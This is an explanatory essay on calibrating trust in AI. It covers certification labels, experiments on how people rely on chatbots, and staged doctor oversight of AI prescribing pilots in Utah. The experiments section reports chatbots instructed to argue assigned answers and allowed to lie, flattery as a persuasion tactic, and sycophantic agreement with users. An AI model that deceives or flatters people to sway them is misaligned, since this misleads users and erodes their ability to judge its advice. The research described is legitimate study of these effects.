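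It can be reasonable to lose more trust in a system after a failure if it was certified. When a system performs much worse than its certificate implied, the user has reason to doubt the issuer, and perhaps the company that displayed the certificate, as well as the system. After the 737 MAX crashes, foreign regulators became less willing to rely on both the aircraft and the FAA's judgement. In Lee and See's terms, a misleading certificate can damage trust in a system's purpose as well as its performance.

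OwnYourAI also reports that certification improved relative AI reliance, or how often people follow the AI when it is right and they would otherwise be wrong. The improvement was greatest with the unreliable AI. People who have seen an AI make mistakes may start to reject its good advice too, and the certificate seems to have counteracted this. A label can therefore still affect what people do after it stops affecting how much they say they trust the system.

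Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. If a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time. A certificate might make the person switch to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of cases, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right on 60 of the questions, the person gains six correct answers and loses four, but if it is right on only 40, the person gains four and loses six. The person follows correct advice more often in both cases, but their overall accuracy falls in the second. To improve calibration, a certificate has to help people accept more correct advice without also making them accept more incorrect advice.

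Experience replaces the certificate faster when mistakes are easy to see. An AI that is often obviously wrong will soon lose people's trust, whatever its certificate, but a small decline in performance can go unnoticed for dozens of trials, as in the phone-screen experiment by Tan and colleagues. Patients who use a medical app twice a year, or who never learn whether its advice was correct, may keep the trust the certificate first gave them. The small drop in vigilance could then matter more than it did in an experiment where people saw how the AI performed.

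### Stating a system's limits

Issuers could try to prevent disappointment and over-reliance by telling users what a system does badly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of telling people such things in advance from the effect of seeing how well the AI performs. A representative sample of 418 people in Britain each assessed 15 skin lesions with the help of an AI that explained its classifications. Ventura and colleagues criticise the common practice of measuring calibration with general trust ratings detached from evidence of performance, an objection that applies to most of the label experiments.

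A statement of limits helps most if it identifies the cases where the system is likely to fail. Suppose a medical AI is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 50% of blurred ones, and three-quarters of the photographs are sharp, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A warning about blurred photographs lets users keep following the AI on the sharp ones and ask a doctor about the rest, whereas a general warning that it "can make mistakes" gives them no reason to treat any photograph differently.

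General warnings can even do harm. Peters and Scharlau gave people simulated AI advice on two image classification tasks and made the advice worse for part of the time. Participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Whatever their instructions, participants also reported more trust after the advice got worse, so neither the warning nor the experience brought their trust into line with the AI's accuracy.

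When an aid is usually right, like the earlier example that is right 80% of the time, people who cannot tell which of its advice is good become less accurate as they reject more of it. Anyone designing a warning label faces the same problem, including labels for chatbots that flatter their users.

### What experts and lay users want from certification

Sarah Gaballah, Nur Efsan Cetinkaya, Magdalena Wischnewski and Angela Sasse interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about what AI certification should involve. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, lay users were more positive about certification and saw it as a clear reason for trust, while experts were more sceptical and wanted to know how robust the certification process was. The interviews show what people consider and why, but groups of 15 are too small to estimate how common these views are.

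Both groups preferred independent certifiers, and only one lay user supported certification by private companies. This agrees with the Swiss survey. Independence would not solve every problem that signalling theory identifies, however, because an independent non-profit organisation can still depend on fees from the companies it certifies. In the interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, people asked for auditors with no financial ties to those companies, which would require someone else to pay, such as a government or an industry-wide fund.

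Lay users favoured annual checks, while experts wanted a new check whenever the AI changed. The experts' proposal fits the product better, because if a developer releases an update every month and the certifier returns once a year, 11 of the 12 versions reach users without a fresh check. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years and includes two audits. That schedule may be reasonable for a company's data protection procedures, but it would leave a long interval between checks of an AI model's accuracy. Checking every small update would be expensive, however, so a certifier would need a rule for which changes are large enough to require a new check.

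Experts and lay users also differed on how to prevent fake certificates. Experts suggested technical measures such as cryptographically protected digital labels, which would let software confirm that a certificate is genuine. Lay users put more emphasis on strict laws and penalties. Scharowski and colleagues point to misuse of the European CE mark, which some manufacturers put on products that do not meet EU standards. Cryptographic checks cannot detect whether a genuine certificate came from a lax audit.

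For high-risk AI, both groups wanted mandatory certification, tests under real conditions and stronger government oversight. A mandatory scheme would remove the choice that leads to adverse selection, because bad companies could not avoid a strict certifier by going uncertified. The scheme would still need to stop them from choosing the most lenient certifier.

Experts added that certifiers of medical AI should test how well doctors perform with the system, not only how well it performs alone. An AI that is right 90% of the time may help little if doctors accept its mistakes and reject its best advice. Testing doctors and AI together would show whether this happens, although the result might not hold for patients who use the system without a doctor.

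## Chatbots in experiments: what users learn from experience

A certificate's influence on trust fades once people have seen how a system performs. Operators of the simulated pasteurising plant could see its faults in their score, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, so they may read hundreds of answers without finding out which ones were wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can learn how reliable a chatbot is by talking to it. People learned when the screen showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

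### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe puts a rock overboard. It falls, because a rock in the canoe displaces its own weight of water, while a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume. In a preliminary test, 81% of people got this wrong. Average accuracy across all the questions was just under 50%, no better than guessing.

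Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for one of the two answers and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched.

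| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
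| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 adults) | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because participants were harder to persuade on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, that question was one the participant felt unsure of. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

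### What feedback taught people

The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the groups of students could have explained the results. The third avoided this problem by randomly assigning who received feedback. With feedback, 67% of people followed a chatbot with a perfect record and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the chatbot with the perfect record and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That comparison included only about 100 people, so a good record could still have had a small benefit, but one far smaller than the 46-point difference with feedback.

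The chatbot was wrong in that conversation, so the 67% doesn't measure good judgement. People who had correctly learned that the chatbot was reliable gave up a correct answer on its advice three times as often as people who had learned that it was unreliable. A good track record makes users more likely to accept both good advice and the occasional mistake.

The design helps explain why people learned so little without feedback. In the first four conversations, the chatbot agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. A chatbot that was always right contradicted people on two questions they had got wrong, and one that was always wrong contradicted them on two they had got right. Since participants had been confident about all four answers, the two chatbots looked much the same to them. Confidence is probably a better guide in everyday life than it was on these questions, where 45%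 of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times. The researchers estimated that 40% would have switched by chance anyway on questions they felt so unsure about. Some of the switching may also have been reasonable. Someone who starts out believing that chatbots are right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen 20 answers, would lower their estimate to 16 ÷ 24, or 67%, after four errors. If they think their own answer has a 60% chance of being right, they should still switch. But participants rated this chatbot only 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, which suggests that many followed advice they no longer trusted.

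Users relied heavily on chatbots from the beginning. In the fourth experiment, they sided with the chatbot in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it, rather than gaining it through experience. This is broadly right, but a good record did seem to increase reliance. In conversations where the chatbot's position did not depend on its record, users sided with it in 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the fifth, after four correct answers. The statistical evidence for that increase is weak.

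It is sensible to rely heavily on a chatbot at first when it is usually right and the user is guessing. GPT-4.5 could answer these questions correctly when nobody had told it to argue for a side. The greater problem is that people who got no feedback did not become more cautious when the chatbot was unreliable.

Jones and colleagues point out that ordinary feedback may come late, have several possible causes, or never come. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job cannot tell whether the advice was bad, and a patient who follows its medical advice may recover for other reasons. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and sees it fail learns much more quickly that something is wrong.

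### Human advisers and one-line hints

Conversation might build trust because people develop a rapport with the chatbot. To test this, some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the answer of "the LLM assistant" (large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Conversations were more persuasive overall, at 42% compared with 17% for hints. But when people had feedback, a good record also raised the success of hints, from 6% to 25%. People may therefore have simply learned that one source was usually right, as the pasteuriser's operators learned about a pump, and the chatbot's arguments may have persuaded them further.

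In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The chatbot, now GPT-5, got people to agree in 83% of all conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the chatbot's success rate in the fifth conversation by 35 percentage points. It raised the human advisers' rate by only six points, an increase that could be due to chance.

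This doesn't mean that people would trust a chatbot more than a knowledgeable person. The human advisers weren't experts, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One, for example, said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who learned from the feedback that such an adviser was right could still doubt their reasoning.

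Participants did not know whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and 53% of those talking to a person thought it was an AI. They were about equally likely to be persuaded whichever they believed it was. The chatbot's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from a general preference for machines.

### Judging an answer by the argument for it

A user without feedback can still look for flaws in what a chatbot says. Jones and colleagues combined the experiments and estimated that chatbots arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points with people who were 90% confident. The larger advantage came mostly from people who were already right and could resist a bad argument. Hints gave true answers no such advantage, so the conversation itself seems to have helped expose mistakes.

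But people who rejected a bad argument did not become more sceptical of its source. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, chatbots without feedback won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 48% when they were wrong, so participants clearly noticed some difference. Yet by the fifth conversation, the chatbot whose arguments they had often rejected was just as persuasive as the other. Participants may have needed more certainty to conclude that a chatbot was unreliable than to keep their own answer.

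Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the chatbot. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly better.

Challenging a chatbot sometimes exposed a false claim. The chatbots retracted their answer in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong one, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a correct one. A retraction therefore almost certainly meant that the original answer was wrong. Retractions by ordinary chatbots don't provide the same assurance, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also give up a correct answer.

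### From one answer to the next

A user who learns that a chatbot's answer was right still has to decide what that implies about the next question. People make such inferences about each other all the time. Someone who can solve a college physics problem can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, but the same inference may fail for an AI.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made an early attempt to measure these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected nearly 19,000 examples in which people estimated how likely an AI was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did generalise from one answer to another, they could be misled. One model worked out an economic quantity correctly but then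 failed at basic arithmetic. In another case, a model correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match but got an almost identical question wrong.

This can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which one model can do arithmetic but no calculus. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and always gets correct answers. After watching the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can do all three. If the user then asks equal numbers of each type of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

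Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when mistakes were so serious that a user should want 99% confidence before relying on it. The evidence for this reversal is modest, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 in the high-stakes case and the best model scored 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation also used a statistical model of people's beliefs instead of real decisions. All eight AI models are now obsolete, and today's would make far fewer of these mistakes.

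Later work suggests that the tendency to judge AI by human standards is more general. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people assume the tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so an error on an easy task lowers their opinion of it more than an error on a hard one. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people also assume that an AI will make the choices they would make. Participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the AI's.

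However, this habit may not always change behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

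More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept performing as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only six cents while the tool's value fell by 20, so participants distinguished better tools from worse ones but reacted too little to the difference. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had poor resolution. They also seem to have undervalued the best tool most. That may have been partly sensible, because they had to write their own instructions to the tool and might have expected to write them badly.

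These participants saw every success and failure, and then a summary. Chatbot users see a less complete record of a far more varied system. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies across tasks in ways users cannot easily infer. Certifying the chatbot's overall accuracy would not solve this problem, because a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be right on only 60% of a particular user's questions.

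### Length, confident wording and flattery

Users who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews other experiments in which people tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers whether or not they were true, and answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented. A confident tone could also make a chatbot seem more competent than it was.

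These signs are often informative when the writer is a person. Someone who knows nothing about a subject usually struggles to write a clear page about it, but a chatbot can write just as well when it is wrong. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Length could have contributed to the chatbot's success, but the experiment did not vary length separately from the quality of the arguments.

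Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Jones and colleagues used another AI to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its method against human raters. When a chatbot's first message praised the participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds that the participant eventually switched were about two and a half times as high. If 60% of participants switched without such praise, that would mean about 79% switched with it.

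The chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion, so this doesn't prove that flattery caused the change. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for the length and tone of the participant's opening message, but only assigning flattery at random could rule it out. Flattery also wasn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

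### Paying people to be right

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants in these experiments for correct answers, so the participants had little to lose from a mistake. People might think harder when mistakes cost them money.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

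In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a later experiment, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People with access to AI answered more often and more confidently even though they were usually wrong, so they were not just delegating to a reliable tool.

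Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. They asked the AI for advice less often and gave more correct answers. But in the same experiment, people with access to AI were right only 17% of the time and declined only 2% of the time. At that accuracy, they lost more than six cents per answer on average, so they would have done better to decline. Even when Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% of those without it.

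Combining payment with feedback had a larger effect. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong and let them consult an AI that was set up to give wrong answers some of the time. One group earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When the AI was wrong, this group answered correctly 46% of the time, compared with 31% in the group without payment or feedback.

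Much of that gain probably came from greater effort rather than better-calibrated trust. Without AI, payment and feedback raised accuracy on a puzzle from 42% to 64%. A faulty AI therefore left the group given payment and feedback 19 points below its accuracy without AI, and the other group 12 points below. Across all their studies, Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted a faulty AI followed it about 73% of the time, and payment with feedback reduced this to 58%.

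Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing it with the other studies suggests that payment gives people a reason to think about each question, while feedback helps them learn which source to doubt. In the work of Jones and colleagues, feedback without payment was enough to make people treat good and bad advisers very differently.

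### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Most users will not get prompt feedback, so developers and lawmakers have looked for other ways to make them cautious. The simplest is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Every participant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues saw one, with an instruction to think critically. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the notice helped, but it did not stop people from following a chatbot that was always wrong.

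A more specific warning might work better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments found that it makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, although they tend to prefer it to an AI that disagrees with them.

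The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, which said one of three things:

- the chatbot was an AI and not a human;
- it was an AI that might agree with users even when they were wrong;
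- it might do this, and such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them. Their results show this gap, but it is smaller than it first appears because the effects on trust were also tiny. The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

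The same warning lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by almost as much, 0.09 standard deviations. This estimate was less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so the warning may have had a small effect that the study could not confirm. The results for making amends were clearer and ruled out even the smallest improvement that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

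Flattery may be harder to discount than a factual error because it concerns the users themselves. A person can accept a warning that a chatbot sometimes flatters people and still think it is right in this case. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and flattery may influence them through this feeling. People who have been in a quarrel also don't get an authoritative verdict on who was at fault.

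General lessons about AI have had similar problems. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a short AI literacy course did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. In Peters and Scharlau's study (described with the certification labels), an instruction to stay sceptical even made performance worse.

A chatbot's wording can instead show when a particular answer is uncertain. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were correct. Like the warning about blurred photographs, this helps people decide which answers to check.

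Careful wording about uncertainty helps users only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If a model is equally confident in true and false answers, the wording won't help users tell them apart. A developer that wants people to enjoy using its chatbot may also prefer a reassuring tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how the models behave, for example by having them offer several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side, but their experiment did not test these changes. If they worked, they would protect users who ignore warnings, much as the redesign of MCAS protected passengers without requiring pilots to react faster.

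### What users say about their own trust

Some evidence suggests that users adjust their trust after encountering errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of ChatGPT in late 2024 and early 2025. About two-thirds of those who used chatbots had noticed a hallucination, a false answer that sounds plausible. Ryser and colleagues concluded that people who encounter such errors learn to trust chatbots more for some purposes than for others, rather than distrusting them altogether. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported less trust when accuracy mattered.

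This is what calibrated trust should look like, but only 11% of the users (about 20 people) described consciously adjusting their trust this way. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust might be correct for someone who was already cautious, or who uses a chatbot only to shorten their own writing. The survey did not measure how accurate the chatbots' answers were, so it cannot show whose trust was calibrated.

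People can also report only the mistakes they notice. Some participants lost trust during the survey itself, when a single confirmed example of a hallucination showed them something they had not learned from months of ordinary use. One had relied on ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

Users' behavior may also not match what they say about a chatbot. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, where nobody received feedback, participants correctly reported that the best chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three about equally often. The warnings about sycophancy also changed what people said about the chatbot more reliably than what they concluded about their quarrel. A survey in which people report becoming more careful is therefore weak evidence that they now reject more wrong answers.

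Laboratory experiments can limit how people check what a chatbot tells them. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. People at home can search for a second opinion, ask a friend or return to the question later, but it is less clear how many do. Ryser and colleagues cite one survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked what an AI told them, and another in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking it.

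## AI prescribing in Utah: loosening supervision in stages

Utah lets a few companies use AI to prescribe medicines under temporary agreements that set aside parts of state law. Doctors check the AI's decisions in these pilots, whereas people who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually have to judge the answer themselves. The doctors start by reviewing every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, and check less as the AI's record grows.

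Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilots with the Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates doctors. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed its agreement in October 2025 and launched its service in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI can issue new prescriptions, for acne only. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

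### What each system may decide

Doctronic's system is a chatbot with a narrow task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, describes a renewal as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
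2. The software matches the name and the drug, then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
4. The system applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

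The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is too complex or the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. When a reporter tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the system refused a request for a normally eligible drug and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The refusal may have been sensible, because the reporter had refilled the prescription recently.

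Nolla's AI depends less on conversation. According to the company's account in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and excludes oral drugs. The system must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

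Nolla's AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the first treatment, while Doctronic's only decides whether a patient should continue a drug that a doctor has already chosen. But Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, and a wrong decision about those could be far more dangerous than choosing the wrong acne cream.

### Who is liable

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and each company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions or pay claims itself. Patients keep their right to sue. The state gives up only its power to enforce certain licensing rules against the companies and their doctors.

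Doctronic's agreement makes an exception to the licensing standards for responsible doctors, which the office's published answers describe as "untouched". The licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI authorised, as long as the doctor did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. An injured patient can pursue the named doctor, even though that doctor may not have considered the case.

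The first pilot also launched with a gap in patient protection. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers and requires Nolla to submit its terms for review before launch.

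Both agreements state that the pilots are not an endorsement by Utah. Nolla may publicize its participation but may not imply that the state vouches for its technology. Patients who see a headline that Utah "approves" the AI could still easily think the state has certified its accuracy, much as website visitors could read too much into a TRUSTe seal.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

Nolla's supervision loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them daily until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

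The office describes the stages for pilots of this type somewhat differently. In its version, two independent doctors review every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if doctors have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed an exclusion such as pregnancy. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

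Under the 3/*n* rule used for the Therac-25, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%, and finding none in 500 would put it at about 0.6%. The table adds the 250 cases that Doctronic's first phase requires. It also shows how the bound changes if reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, and the chance that a pilot includes at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

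| Patients with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound if they notice half | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm has occurred at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 39% |

A clean record over 500 patients is more reassuring for acne creams than it was for the Therac-25 in Tyler, because most mistakes with the creams would irritate the skin or delay better treatment. For a blood thinner, an error rate just under 1.2% would be alarming.

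Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may become less attentive, like drivers supervising a car that steers itself. A second reviewer helps, but two doctors who read the same record can overlook the same thing.

The first patients may also differ from later ones. Suppose only five of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in photographs. If the AI makes no serious error with those five, the result rules out only error rates above 45% for patients like them.

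Doctronic's original agreement had a similar weakness, because it let the company leave the first phase after 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Fortune (2026) had reported this stricter version in January, based on the company's description, although the signed agreement didn't contain it. The agreement also listed rates to measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no pass mark for any of them.

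A weaker system can still reach the pass mark by chance. If doctors would agree with an AI 93% of the time in the long run, it has a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases and about a 10% chance over 300.

The sampling stage has to catch problems that appear later. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, one in 100 contains a serious error, and doctors check 10%. They would find an error about once every five weeks, by which time about ten patients would have received a faulty prescription. The state's rules therefore also require companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full review by doctors.

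### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases.

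The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, and could overturn those objections. If a renewal had counted as correct only when both doctors accepted it, the figure would have been at most 91%. But doctors often disagree about such decisions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

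The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and the company had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

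Doctronic has also advertised that its AI matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study that both of the company's founders co-wrote, and it measures how often treatment plans matched in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, and the 91% from the pilot is better evidence about it. For Nolla, the only figure so far comes from the company, which says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations.

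Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals were too cautious. This would help only if the AI can distinguish those referrals from the others. If it indiscriminately approved half of the cases it now refers, out of 1,000 requests it would grant about 43 renewals that doctors thought safe and 97 that they thought needed more information. The existing record would also be weaker evidence about the new version.

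### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer helps.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the first phase, but it did not settle the board's larger concern, which was whether the AI should later renew prescriptions without prior approval.

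Other critics questioned whether the AI has enough information about a patient. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, hospital notes or a doctor's plan to stop the treatment.

The office accepted much of this in its May memo. It acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. But it pointed out that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without full records. Requiring those records could shut out people with no regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record why any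 patients declined.

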